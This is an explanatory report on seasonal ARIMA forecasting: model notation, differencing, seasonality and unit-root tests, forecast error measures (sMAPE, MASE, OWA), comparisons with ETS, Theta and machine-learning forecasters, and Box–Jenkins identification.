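# Seasonal ARIMA order selection and its accuracy against machine-learning forecasters

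## What do the numbers in (p,d,q)(P,D,Q)s mean, and how is a forecast scored?

A seasonal ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model is a statistical model that forecasts a series of regularly spaced observations, such as monthly sales or quarterly output, from the series' past values and the errors of earlier forecasts. *Introduction to ARIMA models* (Nau, 2014) traces the approach to the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, who worked out in the 1970s how to apply it to business and economic series. Researchers still compare newer forecasters, including neural networks, with it.

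Seven whole numbers, written (p,d,q)(P,D,Q)s, specify the form of a seasonal ARIMA model. Penn State's *Seasonal Models* course notes use monthly sales of cooling fans as an example. Suppose a shop has ten years of these figures, with sales that rise from year to year and peak every summer. The forecaster must choose all seven numbers before the model can predict next year's sales.

| Symbol | What it counts | In the fan series |
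|---|---|---|
| s | Observations in one seasonal cycle | 12 |
| d | Ordinary differences | d = 1: replace each month by its change from the month before |
| D | Seasonal differences | D = 1: replace each month by its change from the same month last year |
| p | Autoregressive terms | p = 1: use last month's value |
| q | Moving-average terms | q = 1: use last month's forecast error |
| P | Seasonal autoregressive terms | P = 1: use the value 12 months back |
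| Q | Seasonal moving-average terms | Q = 1: use the forecast error 12 months back |

The forecaster also makes two smaller decisions that the notation doesn't show, whether to include a constant and whether to take logarithms first. Taking logarithms helps when the summer peaks grow with the level of sales. Software then estimates the coefficients.

### Differencing, and what it is for

The autoregressive and moving-average terms work on a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour does not depend on the date. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) gives the strict definition, in which the joint distribution of the values in a window of any length is the same wherever the window falls in the series. Practitioners usually require only a constant mean, a constant variance, and correlations that depend only on the gap between two observations.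 The fan series does not meet even this weaker definition, because its mean changes between January and July and from one year to the next.

White noise is the simplest stationary series. Its values have mean zero and constant variance, and no value is correlated with any other, so its past values don't help a linear forecast. A good model leaves errors that look like white noise, because the forecast could have used any pattern left in them.

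Summing white noise over time gives a random walk, y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t), where e(t) is the white noise. A random walk wanders without returning to any mean, so it is not stationary. Its change from one period to the next is e(t), so differencing it once makes it stationary. The "integrated" in ARIMA means that the original series is a running sum of a stationary one.

The algebra is easier with the backshift operator B, which moves a series back one step: B y(t) = y(t−1), and B¹² y(t) = y(t−12). An ordinary difference is then (1 − B)y(t) and a monthly seasonal difference is (1 − B¹²)y(t). Applying both gives

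$$(1-B)(1-B^{12})\,y(t) = y(t) - y(t-1) - y(t-12) + y(t-13).$$

This is the latest monthly change minus the same monthly change a year earlier. If fan sales rose by 40 from May to June this year and by 35 last year, the doubly differenced value for this June is 5. The two differences can be taken in either order, as course notes from Florida State University show by working through both. The first 13 of the 120 months lack the earlier values needed, which leaves 107 doubly differenced values.

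An ordinary difference turns a straight-line trend into a constant, and a seasonal difference removes a yearly pattern that repeats exactly. A seasonal difference also turns a straight-line trend into a constant, because each July then differs from the previous one by the same amount, twelve times the monthly slope. The fan series may therefore need only D = 1 and a constant. Analysts usually decide how many differences to take with statistical tests, which the next section covers.

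*ARIMA Models*, a chapter of online course notes, describes how d affects the long-run forecasts of a non-seasonal model with a constant. With d = 0 the forecasts settle at the mean of the series, with d = 1 they approach a sloping straight line, and with d = 2 they approach a parabola. When d is above zero, prediction intervals keep widening with the horizon, and they widen faster the larger d is, which is partly why hardly anyone goes beyond d = 2.

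### Past values and past errors

Call the differenced series w(t). Its values are usually still correlated with one another, and the remaining orders describe how.

An autoregressive term predicts w(t) from an earlier value of the same series. With one such term and no constant, the model is w(t) = φw(t−1) + e(t). If φ = 0.6 and this month is 10 above the mean, the forecasts for the next three months are 6, 3.6 and 2.16 above it, and the effect keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

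A moving-average term uses an earlier error, as in w(t) = e(t) + θe(t−1), where a surprise affects one further month and then disappears. Despite the name, this has little to do with smoothing a series by averaging neighbouring values. The errors can't be observed directly, so software reconstructs them by running the model through the history and recording how far each one-step forecast missed. This works only if mistakes in the early reconstructed errors die out, which for a single term requires θ to lie between −1 and 1. The general condition is called invertibility.

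The seasonal terms P, D and Q work like p, d and q, but at multiples of s. With P = 1, last August's value helps to predict this August's, and P = 2 adds the value from the August before that.

Two functions summarise these correlations. The autocorrelation function (ACF) gives the correlation between w(t) and w(t−k) for each lag k. The partial autocorrelation function (PACF) gives the correlation that remains at lag k after removing the effect of the lags in between. For the autoregressive example above, the ACF runs 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on, but the PACF is 0.6 at lag 1 and zero afterwards, because the value two months ago affects this month's value only through last month's. With a single moving-average term, the pattern is reversed, so the ACF has one spike at lag 1 and the PACF tapers off. Analysts have long chosen p, q, P and Q by looking for these patterns.

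### The full equation

Putting the pieces together gives the model that Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, use as the basis for their automatic order search:

$$\Phi(B^{s})\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^{s})^{D}(1-B)^{d}\,y(t) = c + \Theta(B^{s})\,\theta(B)\,e(t)$$

On the left, (1 − B)ᵈ and (1 − Bˢ)ᴰ do the differencing. The constant is c and the white-noise error is e(t). The other four factors are polynomials in the backshift operator:

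$$\phi(B) = 1-\phi_1 B-\dots-\phi_p B^{p}, \qquad \Phi(B^{s}) = 1-\Phi_1 B^{s}-\dots-\Phi_P B^{Ps}$$

$$\theta(B) = 1+\theta_1 B+\dots+\theta_q B^{q}, \qquad \Theta(B^{s}) = 1+\Theta_1 B^{s}+\dots+\Theta_Q B^{Qs}$$

This report writes the moving-average polynomials with plus signs, following the statistical language R. The SAS software documentation, *Notation for ARIMA Models*, and Gu (2024), in *Seasonal Models*, use minus signs, and the difference can cause errors when people copy coefficients from one program to another. For example, Stoffer, in *ARIMA Models in R*, fitted a (0,1,1)(0,1,1)12 model to the logarithm of a well-known series of airline passenger numbers and got θ = −0.40 and Θ = −0.56. Under the minus convention, the same fitted model has coefficients of +0.40 and +0.56.

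That model is worth expanding by hand, because it is short and turns up constantly. Since p and P are zero, both autoregressive polynomials equal 1, and the left side is the double difference from before. The right side is (1 + θB)(1 + ΘB¹²)e(t). Multiplying out gives

$$y(t)-y(t-1)-y(t-12)+y(t-13) = e(t)+\theta e(t-1)+\Theta e(t-12)+\theta\Theta e(t-13).$$

The last term, an error from 13 months back, appears because the seasonal part operates on the output of the ordinary part. The ordinary part, which links consecutive months, is u(t) = e(t) + θe(t−1). The seasonal part adds Θ times the value of u from 12 months ago, which contains the error from 12 months ago and θ times the error from 13 months ago. For example, if last June's figure included part of last May's error, this June's figure carries over some of that error through last June's.

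An analyst could instead build a non-multiplicative model by listing the lags to include. The multiplicative form covers three lags with two coefficients, which helps when the series is short, but it forces the coefficient at lag 13 to equal θΘ even if another value would fit the data better. With Stoffer's estimates, θΘ is 0.22. According to Penn State's notes, the ACF has a spike at lag 11 as well as the expected ones at lags 1, 12 and 13. This is because w(t) contains Θe(t−12) and the value eleven months earlier contains θe(t−12), so the shared error makes the two correlated.

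A forecast comes from solving the equation for y(t) and setting the unknown future error to zero. Suppose fan sales were 130 this December, 118 last December and 112 last January. Without the error terms, the forecast for next January is 130 + 112 − 118 = 124, which is this December's sales plus last year's change from December to January. If θ = −0.40 and Θ = −0.56, and the model's errors were +5 this December, −2 last January and +3 last December, the corrections are θ × 5 = −2, Θ × −2 = 1.12 and θΘ × 3 = 0.224 × 3 = 0.67. Adding them to 124 gives a forecast of about 123.8.

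The February forecast is calculated the same way, with the January forecast in place of the January value, which is not yet known. From the fourteenth month ahead, the equation contains no past errors, and each forecast month-to-month change equals the one a year earlier.

### The methods it competes with

The simplest benchmark is the seasonal naive forecast, which predicts that next July's value will equal last July's. It has no parameters to estimate, and any method that cannot beat it on seasonal data is hard to justify.

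ETS stands for error, trend, seasonal. These models build on exponential smoothing, which keeps a running estimate of the series' level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation. Fuller versions update a trend and a set of seasonal effects in the same way, and the components can be added or multiplied. Hyndman and Khandakar count 30 such models. The ETS and ARIMA families overlap, but neither contains the other. Simple exponential smoothing, which tracks only a level, gives the same forecasts as ARIMA(0,1,1). The other linear versions also have ARIMA equivalents, but the non-linear versions do not.

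The Theta method had the best score in the M3 forecasting competition on one of the error measures below. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, reduce its standard form to two steps. The forecaster fits a straight line through the whole series, then forecasts by simple exponential smoothing with half of that line's slope added as drift. Halving the slope is a precaution in case the trend weakens. If the data are seasonal, the forecaster removes the seasonal pattern first and restores it at the end.

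A combination averages the forecasts of several methods. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026), for example, includes the plain mean of the Theta, automatic ETS and automatic ARIMA forecasts among the methods it compares.

Machine-learning forecasters need the series as a table. Each row might hold twelve consecutive months as inputs and the thirteenth as the target, with the next row starting one month later. The 120 fan months yield 108 such rows, from which a general-purpose learner, such as an ensemble of decision trees or a neural network, learns to map inputs to target. Hewamalage and colleagues show machine-learning models failing on a steadily rising series because the test values lie outside the range of the training data. Differencing the series first removes most of the problem. They also criticize authors who credit ARIMA with a special ability to handle non-stationary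 data, since ARIMA handles it only by differencing, which can be used with any model.

A local method fits a separate model to each series. ARIMA, ETS and Theta are normally local. A global method fits one set of parameters to many series at once, although it still forecasts each series from that series' own past. With a thousand products and ten years of data each, a global model would have 108,000 rows, while a local one would have 108. This extra data is a large part of the case for machine learning in forecasting, so a comparison on a single series tests flexible learners where they are weakest.

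### Testing on data the model has not used

A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a model will forecast well, because adding terms nearly always improves the fit. The one-step "forecasts" that software prints for the historical period are not a fair test either, because their coefficients are estimated on all of that history, including the months after each forecast. To test a model fairly, forecasters hold out the last part of the series, choose and fit the model on the rest, and only then compare its forecasts with the held-out values. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, the organisers held out 18 observations from each monthly series, 8 from each quarterly one and 6 from each yearly one.

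The result of a test from a single cut-off date, called a fixed origin, can depend on luck. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, notes that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can be enough to put a poor model ahead of a better one. A rolling origin repeats the test from successive cut-offs. With 120 months of data and a 12-month horizon, one could forecast from month 96, then 97, and so on up to 108, which gives 13 overlapping tests instead of one. Castle and colleagues did something similar with the yearly series of the M3 and M4 competitions, forecasting one year ahead from a moving cut-off, and found that the ranking of methods could change with the stretch of data used. M4 has 23,000 yearly series, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the instability.

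Each round of a rolling test must use only the data available at its cut-off. Estimating the seasonal pattern once, from all 120 months, before rolling the origin would leak future data into every forecast.

### sMAPE, MASE and OWA

To compare methods across many series, the error measure has to be free of units. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, divides each absolute error by the average size of the actual value and the forecast. For a horizon of H steps, with ŷ for the forecast and T for the last observation before the cut-off,

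$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y(T+h)-\hat y(T+h)|}{\big(|y(T+h)|+|\hat y(T+h)|\big)/2}.$$

Despite its name, sMAPE is not symmetric. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 67%, so sMAPE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. It also depends on where the scale's zero lies, so the same temperature forecasts score far better in kelvin than in degrees Celsius. If the actual value is zero, any nonzero forecast scores the maximum of 200%, however close it is.

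Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, objected to percentage errors largely because of zeros, which are common in sales data, and proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, as a replacement. It divides the average absolute forecast error by the average error that a naive forecast made on the training data. In the seasonal form that M4 used, the denominator, N, is the average absolute change between each training value and the one a full cycle earlier:

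$$N = \frac{|y(s+1)-y(1)|+|y(s+2)-y(2)|+\dots+|y(T)-y(T-s)|}{T-s}.$$

MASE is then the mean absolute error (MAE) of the forecasts over the H hold-out steps, divided by N:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{N}.$$

For example, a quarterly series might have training values of 20, 30, 40 and 26 in the first year and 24, 33, 46 and 29 in the second, with the third year held out. The year-on-year changes are 4, 3, 6 and 3, and their mean, 4, is the denominator.

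| Quarter | Actual | Model forecast | Absolute error | Seasonal naive | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 26 | 2 | 24 | 4 |
| 2 | 39 | 37 | 2 | 33 | 6 |
| 3 | 52 | 49 | 3 | 46 | 6 |
| 4 | 34 | 33 | 1 | 29 | 5 |
| Mean | | | 2 | | 5.25 |

The model's MASE is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The seasonal naive forecast scores 5.25 / 4 = 1.31 rather than 1 because the series grew faster in the third year than in the second. A MASE above 1 therefore shows that a forecast is worse than naive only if it also exceeds the naive forecast's MASE on the same hold-out.

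Four differences, as in this example, are far too few to estimate the MASE denominator reliably. In simulations of a monthly seasonal ARIMA process, Ebrahim and colleagues found that the denominator's standard deviation across repeated series was 33% of its mean with two years of data and 9% with 200 months. Long histories cause a different problem when a series grows by a steady percentage. Castle and colleagues calculate that the MASE of a naive forecast for such a series rises very roughly in proportion to the length of the history, because the small changes in the early years lower the denominator.

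M4 ranked its point forecasts by a mixture of the two measures, the overall weighted average or OWA:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}\right)$$

The benchmark, Naive 2, tests each series for seasonality, divides out any seasonal pattern it finds, repeats the last adjusted value over the whole horizon and multiplies the pattern back in. Unlike the seasonal naive forecast, it starts from the most recent level, so it is usually harder to beat on a series with a trend. The model in the quarterly example has an sMAPE of 5.4%. If Naive 2 had an sMAPE of 12% and a MASE of 1.25, the ratios of the model's errors to Naive 2's would be 0.45 for sMAPE and 0.40 for MASE, and the OWA, their average, would be 0.425. An OWA below 1 means the model beats the benchmark.

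In the M4 competition, the organisers averaged each measure over all the series before taking the ratios. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series made up 95% of the collection, so a method could forecast hourly data very well with little effect on its overall score.

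## How are the seasonal period and the number of differences chosen?

Forecasters choose s, D and d before the other orders, because the usual way of choosing p, q, P and Q works only among models with the same differencing. It picks the model with the lowest Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a score that is lower for a closer fit and includes a penalty for each coefficient. AIC measures fit by the likelihood, which is how probable the data are under the model, and for an ARIMA model the likelihood is computed on the differenced data. For the ten years of fan sales, a model with d = D = 0 is scored on 120 sales figures, and a model with d = D = 1 is scored on 107 doubly differenced values. Hyndman and Khandakar therefore warn that AIC values at different levels of differencing are not comparable.

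Software can give every model a likelihood for the full series, however many differences it uses, by treating the values before the start of the series as random, with mean zero and a very large variance. Hyndman and Khandakar found that minimizing AIC with these likelihoods tends to produce too many differences, so they use statistical tests to choose D and d and AIC to choose the remaining orders. The period s must be chosen first, because D, P and Q all refer to lags at multiples of s.

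### Finding the seasonal period

The seasonal period usually follows from the calendar. It is 12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly data, and 24 for hourly data with a daily rhythm. For daily data, it is 7 if the series includes weekends and 5 if it covers only working days, but the forecaster may not know which applies. Castle and colleagues point out that the daily series in the M4 competition came without this information. The organisers scored them with a period of 1, which means no seasonality.

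The ACF can help identify the seasonal period when the calendar doesn't suggest one. A yearly pattern in monthly data produces peaks at lags 12, 24 and 36. A trend can hide these peaks because it makes nearby values similar, which raises the autocorrelation at every short lag, so analysts often difference the series once before looking. They can also look for peaks in the spectrum, which shows how much of a series' variance belongs to cycles of each length. The seasonal adjustment program X-13ARIMA-SEATS counts a spectral peak as significant if it is above the median and exceeds both neighbours by at least 6/52 of the plot's range.

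For the M4 benchmarks, the organisers needed a rule that could run on the whole collection without anyone looking at a plot. Their test compares the autocorrelation at the seasonal lag, r(s), with a limit that depends on the autocorrelations at shorter lags. A series of T observations counts as seasonal if

$$|r(s)| > 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{1+2\,\big(r(1)^2+r(2)^2+\dots+r(s-1)^2\big)}{T}}.$$

The square root is the approximate standard error of r(s) if the true autocorrelations are zero from lag s onwards. For a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard errors of zero, so this is a 90% test. The code in *R/benchmarks.R*, adapted from the organisers' code, treats any series shorter than three full cycles (36 observations for monthly data) as non-seasonal without testing it.

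With 120 months of fan sales, the limit at lag 12 is 0.15 if the first eleven autocorrelations are all zero, and 0.38 if they are all 0.5. This adjustment is too small for series with strong persistence. Suppose a series has no seasonality but its autocorrelations fall by only 2% with each lag, from 0.98 at lag 1 to 0.78 at lag 12. The limit is then 0.64, so the test detects a yearly pattern that doesn't exist.

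Castle and colleagues found that most M4 series are about this persistent, so the benchmarks overestimate how many are seasonal. When they applied the same test to changes in the logarithm of each series, they detected seasonality less often. The drop was largest for the daily data, which they had tested with a period of 5 although those series have no seasonality. After a false detection, the Naive 2 benchmark multiplies its forecasts by seasonal factors that are only noise.

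Different seasonality tests can also give different results. *Two Topics in Applying Seasonal Adjustment Diagnostics On Large Sets of Series* (Monsell, 2024) compares two tests on 4,028 employment series that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics seasonally adjusts. The F-test fits a fixed effect for each calendar month and checks whether the effects differ from zero, while the QS test uses the autocorrelations at lags 12 and 24. The QS test found no seasonality in 33% of the series. The F-test found none in 14% to 25%, depending on how Monsell chose the model behind it, and only one of the two tests found seasonality in 19% to 24% of the series. The QS test used just the last eight years of each series, which may explain some of the gap.

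### Several periods, fractional periods and long ones

A seasonal ARIMA model allows only one value of s, but many series have more than one cycle. Hourly electricity demand has a daily cycle of 24 hours, a weekly cycle of 168 hours and, if the data cover several years, a yearly cycle. A model with s = 24 ignores the difference between a Friday and a Saturday. Setting s = 168 covers both the daily and weekly cycles, because a week contains exactly seven days, but differencing at that lag uses a lot of data. The hourly series in M4 have between 700 and 960 observations, or four to six weeks, so one seasonal difference at lag 168 removes the first week, which is up to a quarter of the series.

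Models with long seasonal periods are also slow to fit. If p, q, P and Q are all 1, a standard likelihood computation updates about s + 2 quantities and the covariances between them at every time step. The covariance table has 196 entries when s = 12 and 28,900 when s = 168. In Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R*, the source code of R's automatic search function auto.arima, the function switches to a faster approximate fit whenever the period exceeds 12 or the series has more than 150 observations.

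Some seasonal periods are not whole numbers. A year has 52.18 weeks, and auto.arima rounds this to 52. The model then compares each weekly value with the one 364 days earlier, which is about a day and a quarter short of a year. This hardly matters for a smooth seasonal pattern, but the model can end up comparing the week that contains Christmas with one that doesn't.

One remedy for all three problems is to describe the seasonal pattern with Fourier terms, which are pairs of sine and cosine waves, and leave a non-seasonal ARIMA model to handle the rest:

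$$y(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[a_j\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j t}{s}\right)+b_j\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi j t}{s}\right)\right]+n(t).$$

Here n(t) follows an ARIMA model, and J sets how much detail the pattern can have. The period s can be any positive number, including 52.18. For two cycles, the forecaster adds two sets of waves. Three pairs for the day and three for the week, for example, require 12 coefficients. The drawback is that the pattern stays the same throughout the series, whereas a seasonal difference lets it change from year to year.

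Fourier terms don't work with a seasonal difference at the same period, because they repeat exactly every s steps and the differencing reduces them to zero. Monsell had the same problem with his monthly effects and had to leave seasonal differencing out of those models to avoid estimation errors. When a user supplies extra regressors such as Fourier terms, auto.arima first fits an ordinary regression on them and chooses D and d from the residuals.

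The other common remedy is to remove the seasonality before fitting ARIMA. *ARIMA_PLUS* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the forecasting system of that name in Google's BigQuery data warehouse. The system removes holiday effects, cleans up spikes, extracts one or more seasonal patterns and adjusts for sudden steps in level. It then runs an auto.arima-type search on the remaining trend and adds the seasonal and holiday effects back. On 42 public datasets it forecast more accurately than ordinary ARIMA and several neural networks. Since the system also handles holidays, spikes and steps, that result doesn't show how much extracting the seasonality first helped.

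### How many seasonal differences

Almost all seasonal series need D = 0 or D = 1, and auto.arima allows no more than 1 by default. The choice depends on whether the seasonal pattern is stable. If fan sales peak every July by about the same amount, a fixed effect for each month describes the pattern and D = 0 is enough. If each month instead follows its own random walk from year to year, y(t) = y(t−12) + e(t), the series needs D = 1. A shock that raises one January then raises every later January, and the peak can eventually move to another season.

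Such a series has a seasonal unit root. An ordinary unit root is the same property at lag 1. In the model y(t) = φy(t−1) + e(t), it means that φ is exactly 1, so shocks never fade. Differencing removes a unit root, so testing for one is a natural way to choose D and d.

Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which stands unless the data give strong evidence against it. Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild, in *R/unitRoot.R*, provide three seasonal tests as options for auto.arima:

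| Test | Null hypothesis | Result that leads to D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OCSB (Osborn, Chui, Smith and Birchenhall) | There is a seasonal unit root | The test does not reject the null |
| HEGY (Hylleberg, Engle, Granger and Yoo) | There is a seasonal unit root | The test does not reject the null |
| Canova–Hansen | The seasonal pattern is stable | The test rejects the null |

The OCSB test regresses the doubly differenced series on last year's ordinary change, among other terms. For June, this tests whether the May-to-June change tends to return to normal after an unusually large one the year before. If it does, the coefficient is negative and the seasonal pattern is stable. With a seasonal unit root, the coefficient is zero. For monthly data, the 5% critical value in the R code is about −1.80, so any t-statistic above that leads to a seasonal difference.

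Hyndman and Khandakar originally chose the Canova–Hansen test for auto.arima. Its published critical values stopped at a seasonal period of s = 12, so they computed values for periods up to 365, found that these lay almost exactly on the curve 0.269 × s^0.928, and used the curve for longer periods. The test's null hypothesis includes fixed monthly effects, which a seasonal ARIMA model does not have. When the test kept D at 0, the model therefore had to reproduce a stable seasonal pattern with seasonal autoregressive and moving-average terms. Hyndman and Khandakar still found the test useful.

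The current default replaces the test with a measure of how strong the seasonality is. The software first runs an STL decomposition, which splits the series into a trend T(t), a seasonal component S(t) and a remainder R(t) by repeated local smoothing. To get the seasonal component, STL smooths the Januaries across the years, then the Februaries, and so on. Seasonal strength is then

$$F = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Var}(S+R)}\right).$$

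S + R is the detrended series, so F is the share of its variance that disappears when the seasonal pattern is removed. If detrended fan sales have a variance of 400 and the remainder has a variance of 100, F = 1 − 100/400 = 0.75. The software sets D = 1 if F exceeds 0.64, which happens when the standard deviation of the remainder is less than 60% of that of the detrended series. For fan sales it is 50%, so the software takes a seasonal difference.

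Hyndman and colleagues set the 0.64 threshold by minimizing the MASE of auto.arima forecasts on series from the M3 and M4 competitions. This is a sensible way to tune a forecasting rule, and forecast errors in the original units, unlike AIC values, can be compared across different amounts of differencing. Auto.arima's later scores on M3 and M4 therefore come from a setting tuned on the same collections, but a single threshold shared by thousands of series probably gives little unfair advantage.

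The rule measures how large the seasonal pattern is, not whether it changes. A series with a large, perfectly stable July peak therefore gets D = 1, while the Canova–Hansen test would normally give D = 0. The help page for *unitroot_ndiffs*, a function in a newer R package that uses the same rule, says the rule is not a test for a seasonal unit root but works reasonably well. According to the help page for *unitroot_options*, the newer R implementation of ARIMA has the same 0.64 default, and Nixtla's *Differences*, the documentation of a Python forecasting library, describes a similar heuristic.

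No method can say much about D from very short series. In auto.arima, D is 0 if the data cover two cycles or fewer.

### How many ordinary differences

Software chooses d after D, and tests the seasonally differenced series if D = 1. The reason is algebraic. A seasonal difference factors into an ordinary difference and a sum over twelve months:

$$1-B^{12} = (1-B)(1+B+B^2+\dots+B^{11}).$$

A seasonal difference therefore also removes one ordinary unit root. An analyst who tested the original fan series first would see its trend and take an ordinary difference, which a seasonal difference may make unnecessary.

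The default test is KPSS, after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin. Its null hypothesis is that the series is stationary around a constant level. The test subtracts the mean from each of the n values and keeps a running total of the deviations, C(t). In a stationary series, deviations above and below the mean cancel out and the running total stays small. In a random walk, the series can stay on one side of the mean for a long time, so the total grows large. The test statistic is

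$$\eta = \frac{C(1)^2+C(2)^2+\dots+C(n)^2}{n^2\,\hat\omega^2},$$

where ω̂² estimates the variance of the series with an allowance for correlation between neighbouring values. A value above 0.463 rejects stationarity at the 5% level. The software then differences the series and tests it again, and it stops at the first result that is not significant or when d reaches 2.

The augmented Dickey–Fuller test (ADF) has the opposite null hypothesis, that the series has a unit root. It regresses each change on the previous level:

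$$y(t)-y(t-1) = c+\gamma\,y(t-1)+\text{lagged changes}+e(t).$$

A stationary series tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, so γ is negative. In a random walk, the next change doesn't depend on the level, so γ is zero. The Phillips–Perron test has the same null hypothesis but corrects the test statistic for autocorrelation instead of including lagged changes.

The choice of null hypothesis matters because tests on short series have little power. With ten years of monthly data, a series with φ = 0.95 looks much like a random walk, and a test of either kind will often fail to reject its null. The analyst then takes no difference with KPSS, whose null is stationarity, but one difference with ADF, whose null is a unit root. For instance, a KPSS p-value of 0.08 and an ADF p-value of 0.30 on the same series give d = 0 and d = 1 respectively, although neither test rejects its null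 at the 5% level. Hyndman and Khandakar prefer KPSS because tests with a unit-root null push the choice towards more differences.

In simulations, the right seasonal ARIMA model is harder to identify when an autoregressive coefficient is close to 1. Arlt, Trcka and Arltová (2017), in *The Problem of the SARIMA Model Selection for the Forecasting Purpose*, generated 100 series from each of 14,641 seasonal ARIMA processes and tried to recover the right model from the first 126 of each series' 150 values. One of their two procedures chose the differences with the ADF, Phillips–Perron, KPSS and Canova–Hansen tests and the other orders with residual checks. It succeeded 66% of the time when the ordinary and seasonal autoregressive coefficients were between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 29% of the time when the ordinary coefficient was 0.9 and 22.5% when the seasonal one was 0.9. Some of these failures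 come from errors in p, q, P or Q, but d and D are also an obvious source of error because 0.9 is so close to 1. Real series often have coefficients in this range. When Castle and colleagues estimated a simple autoregressive coefficient for every M4 series, the estimates clustered near 1 at all frequencies.

### Is it worse to difference too much or too little?

White noise shows what an unnecessary difference does. Let e(t) be white noise with variance σ², and take its difference, w(t) = e(t) − e(t−1). The two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

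$$\operatorname{Var}(w(t)) = \sigma^2+\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2.$$

Neighbouring values of w share one error with opposite signs, since w(t) contains −e(t−1) and w(t−1) contains +e(t−1). Their covariance is −σ², and the lag-1 autocorrelation is

$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = -0.5.$$

Differencing white noise doubles its variance and creates a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5. An autocorrelation near −0.5 at lag 1 after differencing, or at lag s after seasonal differencing, therefore suggests that the difference was unnecessary, but doesn't prove it. A series that does need its difference but has a moving-average coefficient of −0.8 has a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.49 after differencing, and in a short series the two cases are indistinguishable.

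An unnecessary difference does less harm to forecasts when the model also has a moving-average term. Without one, an ARIMA(0,1,0) model forecasts white noise by repeating the last value, and its errors have variance 2σ², twice that of a model that forecasts the mean. Its prediction intervals are also far too wide because it treats the series as a random walk. Twelve steps ahead, the model's forecast standard deviation is 4.9σ, but the actual figure is 1.4σ. Adding a moving-average term removes most of the harm, because θ = −1 would cancel the difference exactly. Hyndman and Khandakar's search rejects models that close to the invertibility limit, but even with θ = −0.9 the error variance is only 5% above the minimum.

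Hyndman and Khandakar argue that over-differencing harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals, so they recommend using as few differences as possible. For the first claim, they cite Smith and Yadav (1994), who studied the harm from taking a full difference when a series is only fractionally integrated, an intermediate case in which shocks fade very slowly.

They also cite a dissenter, Hendry (1997), whose *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* drops the assumption that the process behind the data stays the same. In his analysis, most flaws in a model increase the variance of its forecasts without biasing them. The main exception is a shift in the long-run mean, for instance after a change of policy. A stationary model's forecasts then keep returning to the old mean, while a differenced model's forecasts start from the series' current level.

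Suppose φ = 0.5 and the long-run mean jumps from 100 to 110. On average, the first value after the jump is 105 and the second is 107.5. A stationary model that still has the old mean forecasts the second value as 100 + 0.5 × 5 = 102.5, which is 5 too low. The naive forecast, which repeats the last value, is 105, or 2.5 too low. One step later, the stationary model is again 5 too low and the naive forecast is only 1.25 too low. The difference between the two errors keeps growing until someone re-estimates the model.

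The extra difference increases the variance of the forecast errors. With φ = 0.5 and no shift, the naive forecast's error variance is a third larger than the stationary model's at one step and twice as large at long horizons. For the second value after the jump, the naive forecast has the lower expected squared error (squared bias plus variance) if the standard deviation of the noise is below 7.5, and the stationary model does if it is above. Hendry acknowledges the larger variance at longer horizons and notes that a forecast which differences twice may "over-insure", meaning that it is never badly wrong but predicts nothing of interest.

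Hyndman and Khandakar's advice is right when the mean is stable and the series is clearly stationary, although ignoring it does little harm if the model includes a moving-average term. When the mean shifts often, as it does in much economic data, Hendry's argument is stronger, at least for short horizons.

Near the unit root, an extra difference can improve forecasts even without shifts. For series with φ between 0.90 and 0.95, Arlt and colleagues found that a model with d = 1 forecast better than the correct stationary model. They suggest this is because the correct model's coefficients are harder to estimate. Setting φ to 1 is slightly wrong, but it avoids the estimation error. This makes d = 1 a reasonable choice for many series that are persistent but stationary.

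Castle, Doornik and Hendry's own M4 entry averaged several forecasts and used some differencing to protect against shifts. An analyst with a single important series can also compare d = 0 and d = 1 directly. AIC values are not comparable between the two, but a rolling-origin test works because both give forecasts in the original units.

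## How are p, q, P and Q read from autocorrelation plots?

After differencing, the forecaster has a series w(t) that looks stationary and must decide how many autoregressive and moving-average terms to fit to it. The traditional approach, the Box–Jenkins method, is to plot the ACF and PACF of w(t), fit the model that the plots suggest, and check whether the errors look like white noise. Box and Jenkins set out the method in a book first published in 1970, but the models are older. According to *ARMA Models and the Box-Jenkins Methodology* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1997), statisticians had the theory by 1938 but could not apply it to real series until the mid-1960s, when computers became cheap enough to estimate the coefficients.

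### Identification, estimation and checking

The fourth edition of the book, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Stochastic Model Building*, divides model building into three stages. In identification, the analyst uses the data and any knowledge of how they arose to choose a few models with few parameters. In estimation, software finds the best-fitting coefficients on the assumption that the model's form is right. In diagnostic checking, the analyst looks for signs that the form is wrong. A fault usually suggests a better model, and the cycle starts again.

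In O'Reilly's *Model Identification*, another excerpt from the book, Box and his co-authors call the first stage "necessarily inexact", because mathematics can't settle which kinds of series occur in the world.

### What each kind of term looks like

The PACF at lag k is the last coefficient in a regression of w(t) on its k previous values. If the true model has only p autoregressive terms, the PACF is zero beyond lag p, while the ACF tapers off, as it did for the single autoregressive term in the first section.

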